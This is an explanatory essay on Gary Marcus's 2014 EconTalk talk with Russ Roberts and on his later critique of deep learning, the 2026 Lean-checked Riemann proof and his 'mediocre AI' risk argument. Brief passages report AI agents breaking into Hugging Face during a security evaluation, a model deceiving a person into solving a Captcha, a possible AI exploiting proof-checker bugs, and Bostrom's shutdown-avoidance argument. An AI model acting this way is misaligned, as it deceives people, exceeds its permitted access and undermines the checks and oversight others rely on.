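# Gary Marcus and Russ Roberts on the limits and dangers of AI: the 2014 EconTalk conversation and what followed

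## The December 2014 conversation

On 15 December 2014, the weekly economics podcast EconTalk released a 58-minute conversation about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) between its host, the economist Russ Roberts, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus defended two positions that seldom go together. He thought machines with the flexibility of a human mind were decades away, perhaps centuries, and that people who expected them in about fifteen years were wrong. He also thought AI was worth worrying about, because software was controlling more and more of the world and nobody had a good idea how to control it.

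Roberts earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago under the Nobel laureate Gary Becker and, according to Reason, has taught at universities including George Mason, Washington University and Stanford. He came to AI as a curious outsider. His other episodes that winter covered infant mortality, the end of socialism and private schools in slums.

Marcus was a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He had written books on language and the mind, including *The Algebraic Mind* and *Kluge*, and often contributed to The New Yorker and The New York Times. Edge's *Gary Marcus* describes him as chief executive and co-founder of Geometric Intelligence, a young AI company, so he would soon have a commercial stake in the field he criticised. The 2014 episode is his only known appearance on EconTalk. Econlib, which publishes the podcast, lists several conversations about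 AI between January and September 2025, none with Marcus.

On 1 December, two weeks before the Marcus episode, Roberts released an interview with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people would threaten human existence unless people acted early to reduce the risk. The day after the interview came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the BBC a similar warning, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had been warning of the danger all autumn. Roberts named all three men and asked Marcus why they had become so worried.

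### What AI could do in 2014

Roberts was thinking of the progress on his listeners' phones, in Google Translate, Apple's voice assistant Siri, and the navigation app Waze. Researchers were more excited about deep learning, which was then about two years into its boom.

Deep learning means training networks with many layers of simple numerical units on examples, so that they learn patterns without hand-written rules. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a single number to the next layer. Given the pixels of a photograph, the network outputs a guess, such as "dog". When the guess is wrong, the training program calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After millions of these corrections, the network can label photographs it wasn't trained on. In 2012 a network of this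 type from the University of Toronto won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the big technology companies began hiring people who knew how to build one.

Symbol manipulation is older, and most ordinary software uses it. The computer works with explicit variables and rules, as in algebra. For example, if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. This rule holds for any three people, including people the computer has no data on, and a person can read the rule and check it. But people have to write the rules, and nobody has managed to write a usable set for telling dogs from cats in photographs. Marcus wanted to keep both methods. According to the summary given by Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, a later interview, he thinks the features that make neural networks powerful also keep them from developing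 common sense, and that AI should combine neural networks with a more symbolic approach.

### How far off?

In one of two long exchanges that the blog Afflictor transcribed from the episode, Roberts began with the optimists' best complaint. People say computers will never do some particular thing, and when computers do it, the same people say it was easy and name another. Roberts granted that Translate, Siri and Waze were remarkable, but he agreed with Marcus that they were only narrowly smart, calling them "idiot savants". He asked whether the rest was just a matter of time.

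Marcus said that a machine with the flexibility of human intelligence was probably possible, a bigger concession than his reputation as a sceptic would suggest. He saw no obstacle in principle, doubted that anyone in the field saw one, and found the philosophers who had argued for one unconvincing. But he flatly ruled out the prediction by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that true artificial intelligence would arrive in about 15 years, or around 2029. He thought it might come within the century. He accepted only part of the complaint about moving goalposts. He agreed with the old observation that people stop calling something AI and start calling it engineering once it works, but thought that the goal had shifted less than Roberts supposed.

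"Flexibility" is a vague term for a forecast, but Marcus (2016) made it more specific in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*. He acknowledged that brute force, meaning lots of data and computing, worked well for recognising speech, reading licence plates and sorting things into categories. People were still much better at understanding sentences, paragraphs and whole books, where each piece of prose connects to the next. A keyword search can find any sentence on the web if the user has the right keywords, but it does so without understanding the sentence. He advised AI researchers to turn back to psychology and find out how people understand language.

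Roberts then remarked that many people in AI seemed to think strong AI was only a matter of time and would have enormous consequences. Marcus replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had collected old predictions of when AI would arrive. He said the predictions typically put it 20 years away, and had done so even in 1955. He added a joke from the field that researchers say 20 years because they can get a grant for it, whereas they would have to deliver on a promise of five years and nobody would talk to them if they said a hundred.

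If the forecasters of 1955 had been right, those of 1965 should have predicted a wait of ten years. Instead, the predicted wait never shrank, which shows that the forecasters were not measuring anything. A listener in 2014 therefore had little reason to trust the latest forecasts, but also no reason to expect a longer wait. Sixty years of worthless predictions are compatible with AI arriving in 15 years or in 150, so Marcus's confidence that Kurzweil was wrong had to rest on what he knew about the machines themselves.

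### Faster chips and bigger data

One such reason, according to Roberts's published summary of the episode in *EconTalk Archives, 2014*, was Marcus's argument that the exponential improvements in technology had so far been in hardware and not in software.

The distinction matters because forecasts like Kurzweil's rely heavily on the growth of computing power. For decades the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years, a rate that multiplies the number by roughly a million in forty years. But running a program a million times faster does not make it understand a question it didn't understand before. If what is missing is an idea about how minds work, nobody can predict from the growth in chip performance when someone will have that idea.

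Deep learning was already a problem for this argument in 2014, because better hardware had made old software work. The main training method and the basic design of the networks that recognised images both dated from the 1980s. The networks became good when researchers had enough labelled pictures and could train on fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Marcus could fairly reply that recognising a dog is a long way from understanding a paragraph, and that nobody had shown that the same approach would work for both. That question was still open, and most of his later quarrel with the field was about it.

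The summary is just as brief about his other complaint. In it, he and Roberts discuss the shortcomings of the emphasis on correlations in "big data", then the fashionable name for drawing conclusions from enormous collections of records, such as web searches or phone logs. Marcus had been writing about big data for over a year. The bibliography *Recent Critiques of Big Data* dates his New Yorker article "Steamrolled by Big Data" to April 2013 and lists many other critics, including the journalist Tim Harford in the Financial Times.

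Marcus and Davis (2014), in *Eight (No, Nine!) Problems With Big Data*, made the complaint at more length in The New York Times eight months before the podcast. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at the same university as Marcus. They accepted that big data is very good at detecting correlations, even subtle ones that would not show up in a smaller data set, but objected that it never shows which correlations are meaningful. Durusau (2014), in a blog post with the same title published the same day, quotes their example of the United States murder rate and the market share of the web browser Internet Explorer, which both fell sharply from 2006 to 2011 and were well correlated.

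It is worth seeing how easily this happens. Suppose that two quantities have no connection, but that each falls by a steady amount every year, plus or minus some random wobble. Let *b* be the yearly fall and *s* the typical size (the standard deviation) of the wobble, and suppose that the ratio *s*/*b* is the same for both. The correlation to expect between them is then roughly

*r* = *V* / (*V* + (*s*/*b*)²)

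where *V* is the variance of the year numbers. For six consecutive years *V* is 35/12, or about 2.9. If the wobble is half as large as the yearly fall, *r* comes out at about 0.92, which looks like a very strong relationship. Even with a wobble as large as the fall itself it is about 0.74. Nothing went into the calculation except that both quantities were going down. A simple check is to correlate the yearly changes instead of the levels. The shared trend then drops out, and in this made-up case the expected correlation is zero.

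More data makes this problem worse in one respect. A collection of 1,000 unrelated quantities contains 499,500 possible pairs. If a researcher accepts any correlation that would arise by chance only one time in twenty, about 25,000 of those pairs will pass. A program that searches for patterns will find them all, but it cannot determine that browsers do not cause murders. People know this because they have some idea of what a browser is and why people kill each other. Such a correlation can fail when circumstances change, as this one did in 2020, when American murders rose steeply although Internet Explorer had almost no users left.

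Brookings' *TechTank Response to Problems with Big Data* replied to the op-ed that Marcus and Davis had blamed big data for problems that belong to statistics in general, and that big data can establish causes if the necessary data are available and certain assumptions hold. Both points are correct. The browser example would be just as misleading with a small dataset. But the second point supports most of Marcus's argument, because the assumptions have to come from somebody who understands the situation, not from more records. Marcus was asking whether correlation could be a route to intelligence, and for that question the assumptions matter most.

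Marcus and Davis did not want anyone to give up on large data sets either. In a shorter version that the Star Tribune reprinted, they called big data an important resource that was here to stay. But they thought its showpieces, such as Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, were minor compared with antibiotics or the airplane.

Roberts had his own interest in the subject. The following week he interviewed Joshua Angrist, an econometrician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and also challenged Angrist's argument that better research design had let economists uncover causes in messy economic data more credibly.

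### Why a sceptic was worried

Roberts was more dismissive of the danger of AI than Marcus, the reverse of what one might expect. In the second exchange that Afflictor reproduced, he told Marcus that there had been hardly any progress, and that nobody was close to understanding how the brain works or to building a machine that could think, learn and improve itself. He asked why people had suddenly become obsessed with the threat.

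Marcus could not really explain the timing. Perhaps it was Bostrom's book, or hype that had made AI seem closer than it was. But he thought the worry was sound, and had thought so before it was respectable. When he had wanted to write about it for The New Yorker a couple of years earlier, his editor had advised him not to, because he had a reputation as a sober scientist and this would sound like science fiction. After some back and forth, he got part of what he wanted to say into the magazine.

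Marcus began by conceding Roberts's point about progress. He said that nothing too exciting would happen in the next decade, and that nobody in the field expected a machine like HAL, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001*, within ten years. This part of his forecast ran to December 2024.

Marcus still thought AI was worth worrying about because the harm a program can do depends on what it is connected to. A coding error in a game of Angry Birds on a phone with no internet connection might, at worst, crash the phone. A faulty program connected to the stock market can lose a fortune before anyone reacts. Marcus recalled a company that had lost a hundred million dollars in a few minutes and had maybe gone out of business. He was probably thinking of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. A rival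 took the firm over the next year. Marcus noted that nobody had died in that case, but that machines could already control trains, where a mistake can kill people. He expected people to hand over control of more and more such things.

This answers Roberts, because if the danger comes from a program's authority, the program's inability to think is no reassurance. A stupid program in charge of the trains might well be more dangerous than a clever one. Marcus remarked that it might be better not to talk about the machines' intentions at all. He could therefore worry about AI without contradicting his view that real intelligence was a long way off.

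Marcus's response to Hawking was weaker. He assumed that machines would eventually be smarter than people but doubted that human extinction would inevitably follow, because computers had been getting smarter for years without showing any interest in anyone's property or health. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* already allows for this indifference. A machine does not need to hate people to be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, and people hold resources it could use and might switch it off. The computers of 2014 pursued no goals of that kind and could not have seized anything if they had, so their behaviour is poor evidence about machines that could. Marcus did say that he was not sure things were as bad as Hawking thought, and that there was at least a potential risk.

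He was most bothered that anyone could build any program they liked, with very little regulation. He compared this, "in little ways", to the Wild West, and said that nobody even had a theory of what better rules would look like.

His own proposal, in Roberts's summary, was to raise standards in programming to reduce mistakes that would be catastrophic if advanced AI did arrive. The trading loss shows why this makes sense. Aviation authorities require extensive evidence from manufacturers that flight-control software does what its designers specified, and other industries could require the same before giving a program access to markets or railways. The strictest form of such evidence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification.

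But such standards suit software that people write line by line, where a programmer can find the bug in a trading system and point to it. A deep-learning system's behaviour comes from millions of weights that no one chose, and a network can mistake a lorry for open sky even if the code that trained it and the code that runs it are both free of bugs. To prove such a network correct, someone would first have to write down exactly what counts as a lorry in an image, and if anyone could do that, there would have been no need to train the network. Higher standards would still help with the ordinary software around it, including the code that decides how much the network's output affects the brakes.

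## Marcus's case that deep learning has limits, from 2015 to 2026

Marcus's doubts in 2014 went back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, where he argued that the usual kind of neural network learns to handle cases like its training examples, whereas people learn rules that they can apply to anything. His best illustration uses four binary digits.

### Copying even numbers

A small network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number. It is trained to copy its input; for example, given 1010 it should output 1010. All the training examples are even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. After training, the network copies even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it outputs 1110. Most people who had seen the same examples would answer 1111.

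The arithmetic shows why. Call the input digits *x*₁ to *x*₄. The output unit for the last digit computes

*y*₄ = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄)

where the *w*s are weights, *b* is one more adjustable number, and σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After each example, a standard training program changes each weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = −η(*y*₄ − *t*₄)*x*ᵢ

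where *t*₄ is the right answer and η is a small positive step size. The right answer for this unit is always 0, so the training pushes *b* and the first three weights down until the unit outputs something close to 0 whatever the input. The fourth weight never changes, because *x*₄ is 0 in every example. When 1111 arrives, the unit adds up several numbers that training has pushed down and one that it has never touched, and outputs roughly 0. The other three output units have learned to copy, but each has its own weights, so their success does nothing for the fourth. An extra layer in the middle doesn't help either, since the last output unit still gets no practice at producing a 1.

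"Copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every training example as well as "copy all four", so the network has not, strictly speaking, made a mistake. More even examples could not separate the two rules. The example does show that people strongly prefer the rule with a variable in it (for any *x*, output *x*) and use it on cases that differ in kind from the ones they have seen. Babies seem to do something similar. In *Deep Learning*, his most detailed critique of the field, Marcus (2018) cites his earlier experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked up abstract, language-like rules in two minutes.

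Newer network designs avoid the problem by sharing weights. If every output digit uses the same two numbers, *y*ᵢ = σ(*ax*ᵢ + *c*), training makes *a* large because even numbers contain plenty of 1s in the first three places. The same *a* applies to the last digit, so the network answers 1111 even though that digit was never 1 in training. Image-recognition networks share weights in this way across the positions in a picture. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, applies the same weights to every position in a text and can also carry a symbol from one position to another.

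Marcus could reply, correctly for this example, that the designer has supplied by hand the generalisation that the network failed to learn. But the designer only had to assume that all positions work alike, which is a much smaller contribution than a rule about copying, and the same assumption is useful for thousands of other tasks. The weakness remains in a narrower form, because the weights for a symbol that never appears in training, say a 2, stay untrained. Few symbols are new to a model trained on much of the web, so the argument came to be about unfamiliar situations instead.

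### The charges

In the 2018 paper, Marcus distinguishes interpolation (filling in between known examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them). He writes that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique but deep learning. Because data are finite, a system eventually has to extrapolate, and he lists ten difficulties that follow from this or add to it.

The first limit is that deep learning needs a lot of data. Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they have a schmister. The network that won the 2012 image contest had 60 million adjustable numbers and needed about a million labelled pictures to learn roughly a thousand categories. In 2018, nobody could teach such a network a new category by giving it a definition.

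He also argues that what the networks learn is brittle. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built systems that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. One of them was said in a popular video to have realised that tunnelling through the wall was the best way to win. But when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a slightly different height, or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, a more advanced DeepMind system failed. Marcus's own team at Geometric Intelligence got similar results with a slalom game. He also describes an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages that sixteen question-answering models had to read, and the models' average accuracy dropped from 75% to 36%.

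These were good experiments, and they show that people had read far too much into the systems' scores. They don't establish whether the limits are permanent. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey from an earlier round of the argument. Dreyfus was mainly criticizing AI built on symbols and rules. If similar complaints apply to both approaches, some may reflect how hard the problems are rather than a defect peculiar to neural networks.

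*Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, is largely about AI's lack of a stable model of the world, meaning a running record of who and what is present, where things are, and what would happen if something changed. In one of their examples, from a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder, a boy who has found a wallet asks a man whether he has lost one, and the man slaps his hand to his pocket. Any reader understands that the man is checking for his wallet and has only just begun to worry about it, although Wilder never explains this. Marcus and Davis thought that a system that only tracked how words go together would miss it.

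Marcus soon found many examples of these limits in language models. In January 2020 he typed into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asked where they were. The model generated the reply that they were at his mother's house. This was a minor hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Language models can produce such statements because they learn which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false.

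Marcus had described a related problem in *The Algebraic Mind*. If a network represents each person by a set of features and is trained on the fact that his aunt Esther won the lottery, it will tend to output that similar women won it too, because they share the weights that the training changed. Ordinary database software avoids this problem because it keeps a separate record for each person.

### The hybrid remedy and the replies

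Marcus wanted to fix these faults with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed four steps towards robust AI: a hybrid design, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge (some of it built in from the start), the ability to reason with that knowledge, and models of the situation at hand. In the dry-cleaning case, a neural network would read the sentence and record that the clothes are at the cleaner's. The system would then apply a symbolic rule that things stay where they are until somebody moves them, and conclude that the clothes are still there because nobody has collected them.

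But someone has to supply the rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, and after more than three decades it had no success comparable to deep learning's. Later language models answered questions like the one about the clothes without such rules. This was a recurring problem for Marcus, because a single wrong answer makes a vivid example, but the next model may get it right, and then critics have to find another.

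Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning published what is probably the best reply to Marcus in the magazine Noema in 2022. They accepted that intelligent systems need to manipulate symbols but denied that this ability must be built in, since people learn algebra and a network might learn it too. Both camps want machines that can reason with variables and disagree about where that ability comes from, which is a narrower dispute than the heated debate suggested.

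Some evidence already supported the learning side. In a 2019 paper listed in the bibliography of *The Next Decade in AI*, Felix Hill, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had reported that an ordinary network could carry out unfamiliar combinations of instructions in a simulated world. Its success depended heavily on how rich and varied that world was. A network's failure in a bare laboratory task may therefore be due as much to the task as to the network.

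Lampinen has since made this a general complaint. In *Setting your own homework* (2026) he argues that researchers who think human cognition is symbolic tend to test the idea on tasks made of simple rules and discrete elements. One recent experiment asked people to work out how one list of whole numbers turned into another, and the experimenters had defined every transformation as a short program. Anything that does well on such a task must behave roughly like a program, so success is weak evidence that people think in programs elsewhere. Lampinen does not discuss the copying example, but it is open to the same objection, because it compares a network with a rule on a problem that consists entirely of that rule. Marcus can still reply that real life contains such problems, including arithmetic, and that a general intelligence should handle them too.

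### Hitting a wall

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that the steady gains from making models bigger were an observed trend that might stop, and that better word prediction was not the same as better understanding. The headline was badly wrong as a forecast about the next year or two, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March.

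The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, counts at least three waves of claims that deep learning had hit a wall. The first began with the Nautilus essay, although Marcus had already asked in 2018 whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and said then that he had anticipated one in 2012. The second came in late 2024, when several news organisations reported that bigger models were bringing smaller improvements. The third followed GPT-5, which disappointed many people in August 2025. Marcus wrote in The New York Times that September that scaling up would not lead to AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He urged researchers to borrow from cognitive science and to give their systems models of the world, some built-in knowledge and a mix of neural and symbolic methods.

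Lovely thinks progress continued because researchers kept changing methods. Each method yields large gains for a while, and by the time those gains shrink, researchers have moved on to another. The 2024 wall roughly coincided with OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Its developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as solving a math problem or fixing a bug.

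On this account, Marcus had a point that size alone was not enough, and those who expected it to do everything were wrong. But he had expected that closing the gap would take a different kind of AI, and it mostly took more training of neural networks. In his favour, a reward for a correct proof or a working program often depends on ordinary software that checks the answer, so symbol manipulation had a part in the training even where the finished model was a neural network.

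### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of the charge that deep learning is brittle. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, had his own doubts about deep learning, and Marcus opened his 2018 paper with a quotation from him about "diminishing returns". According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people could solve every game when the test came out in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1%.

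By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the result still depends a good deal on the software around the model, which is a mild form of brittleness. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Even so, scores rose from almost nothing to 70% in eight months, whereas in 2018 a different paddle height was enough to defeat one of these systems. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cannot cope with novelty.

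Hybrids have also had smaller successes on the earlier ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either system alone. For anyone short of money or computing power, this is an argument for Marcus's approach. But Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the combination was not necessary for a high score.

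### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In its simplest form, it is the claim that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *n*. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

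Lean works purely by symbol manipulation. A proof in Lean is a chain of statements, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it. A language model can therefore guess freely, because if it invents a theorem or skips a case, the code does not compile. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction so far, while several without them had.

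Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that its significance was limited. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and thought that current AI could not have done it alone. He described Lean as a special-purpose symbolic AI system and pointed out that it draws on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics written by many people over several years. Biology and business have no comparable library. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and he compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

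The essay does not go as far as calling the proof an example of the hybrid approach Marcus had been asking for. But in July 2025 he argued in his newsletter that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which did better when they could run computer code, had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. By that standard, Claude working with Lean is also neurosymbolic AI.

The Riemann proof supports some of Marcus's claims better than others. In 2018 he said that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it, and the proof fits that well, because nobody could have trusted a quarter of a million pages of argument from a language model without a mechanical check. But he also said that deep learning had no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure and struggled with open-ended inference. Lean checked the proof, but Claude and Alpöge found it and expressed it in millions of lines of deeply nested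 formal code. Using a proof checker should not count as evidence that a model cannot reason, just as it does not for a mathematician.

Marcus's emphasis on the human part is reasonable up to a point. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, writing in Quanta Magazine, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So models can do some original mathematics nearly alone, though not yet the work that Alpöge guided. Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit than he gave himself.

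The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. Marcus has a good point about checking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the people most frightened by the proof, agrees with him about it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to carry over to anything that "you can definitely test". Marcus considers that field narrow, but Yudkowsky thinks it is wide and includes the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky added that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

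### A mistaken attack on the proof

On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Nielsen, who describes herself as a graduate student in physics, claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. Caution was reasonable that day. Aaronson pointed out that Lean's kernel has had bugs, some of which once let people prove that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such a bug to "prove" something false. He saw no sign of that here and bet that the proof would stand.

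The groups that maintain Lean and mathlib settled the matter the next day. Torres explains that they checked whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. The proof passed all four checks, and the maintainers announced that they had full confidence in it. To overturn it, a critic would have to show that one of these checks was wrong. Nielsen still insisted on 23 November that the code did not prove the hypothesis.

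Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, an article about the affair, reports that Marcus took Nielsen's side and helped to spread the claims. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's essay of 22 November, in which he states in the headline that Alpöge has solved the problem and does not mention Nielsen. The essay is the better guide to his considered position, since its whole argument depends on the proof being sound. But Marcus has complained for years that people accept exciting claims about AI without checking them, and here he publicized an exciting claim against AI when the checks were unusually good.

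### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also backed his view with a bet, made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, their account of the bet, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become truly general.

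The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
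- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task as feasible with modest resources, for instance a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it.

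At these stakes, Brundage would need to be more than about 91% confident of winning to expect a profit (20,000 / 22,000). He wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of the three prize-calibre ones. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

That estimate is nearly two years old. The bet is still open, with about thirteen months to run, and results from 2026 have improved Brundage's chances on at least two of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the video-game task. The Riemann proof makes converting ordinary published proofs look achievable too, although the terms require success on all 20 papers. The proof might also have counted as the great discovery if the judges accepted mathematics as science, but Alpöge's months of guidance probably rule it out.

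## Danger from unreliable AI, and Roberts's later interviews

AI could do a great deal of harm even if Marcus won that bet. In 2014 he told Roberts that the harm a program can do depends on what people connect it to. In the spring of 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, he developed that remark into an argument about language models.

### Mediocre AI

In late March 2023 Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he had begun to worry alongside Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He still thought that language models had little to do with AGI, although some readers assumed he had changed his mind. He also did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. Much of the writing on AI risk was about superintelligence, but he thought a machine could cause serious trouble without it. In the near term he worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning AI that is unreliable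 but widely deployed.

With what he said and wrote over the following year or so, the argument comes to this:

- Language models are unreliable, and nobody has much control over what they do.
- Companies are putting them in front of huge numbers of people and giving them access to other software.
- People trust them more than they deserve.
- Criminals and terrorists can use them.
- So AI can do serious harm now, whether or not superintelligence is near.

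Intelligence was left off the list on purpose. Marcus wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

The claim about unreliability can still apply to later models, even though they make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Marcus was writing about. The total number of errors is the error rate times the number of uses, so if the rate halves while use grows tenfold, there are five times as many errors. Errors also accumulate in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

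More capable AI systems can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in supports what Marcus said about access and control, but "mediocre AI" was too narrow a name for the risk, because these agents were not mediocre.

His own example of access was a startup called Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. A company that could lose money and customers by connecting a bad model to something important has good reason to wait until the model works. That incentive is weak when the loss falls on strangers. Knight Capital, the trading firm brought down by its own software in 2012, bore the loss itself and still took too little care. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers with direct access to markets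 to have controls that would stop faulty orders, and it later fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule.

Marcus wrote less in March about misplaced trust, but the argument depends on it, because an unreliable adviser does little harm if everyone checks the advice. A good example came in June 2023, when a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

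People learn from mistakes, and a lot of lawyers heard about that fine, but people also learn to stop checking a system that is usually right. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users catch 95% of the errors. Then 0.5% of the answers mislead somebody. If the next model gets only 1% wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch just 20% of the errors, then 0.8% of the answers mislead somebody, and the better model does more damage. These numbers are invented, and with more careful users the better model would do less damage, but the example shows that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less damage.

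On criminals, Marcus relied on a new report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that language models would let fraudsters write convincing messages faster and in far greater numbers, imitate the style of particular people, and help terrorists gather information. He added that OpenAI had seen a model trick a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. He then went much further, suggesting that terrorists with such help might start a nuclear war or release a germ more harmful than the covid-19 virus.

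This is the weakest part of the case, because it conflicts with the complaint about unreliability. Mediocre AI is good enough for phishing, since a fraudster needs a model to be fluent but not truthful. But someone trying to make a pathogen needs instructions that work, and a model that invents court cases will probably invent laboratory steps too. The worst outcomes on Marcus's list therefore require much better AI than the kind he was describing.

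Marcus did not estimate how likely any of this was. He had mentioned 1% in a tweet, but called it a thought experiment and wrote that "we have no earthly idea" how likely such scenarios are. In a podcast roundtable that July with Yudkowsky and Aaronson, which Aaronson posted on his blog, Marcus said he didn't find extinction particularly likely. He was worried about "mayhem" caused by machines that nobody knows how to make follow instructions. Yudkowsky replied that people will probably end up dead if they build something much smarter than themselves that does not care about them. His reply is compatible with Marcus's premises but implies that Marcus left out the worst case. Marcus had partly allowed for this in March, when he called language models a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be even harder to control.

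Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, had asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers. Marcus thought the ranking was a distraction, since sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and doctors still treat it. That is a fair reason to work on AI risk at all, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how many inspectors to hire.

### The pause letter and the Senate

Marcus also signed an open letter that month from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Two months later, Marcus did not sign a shorter statement, backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that called on world leaders to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.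 He told an interviewer that poorly controlled AI posed many risks but "maybe not literally existential" ones (Taipei Times, 2023).

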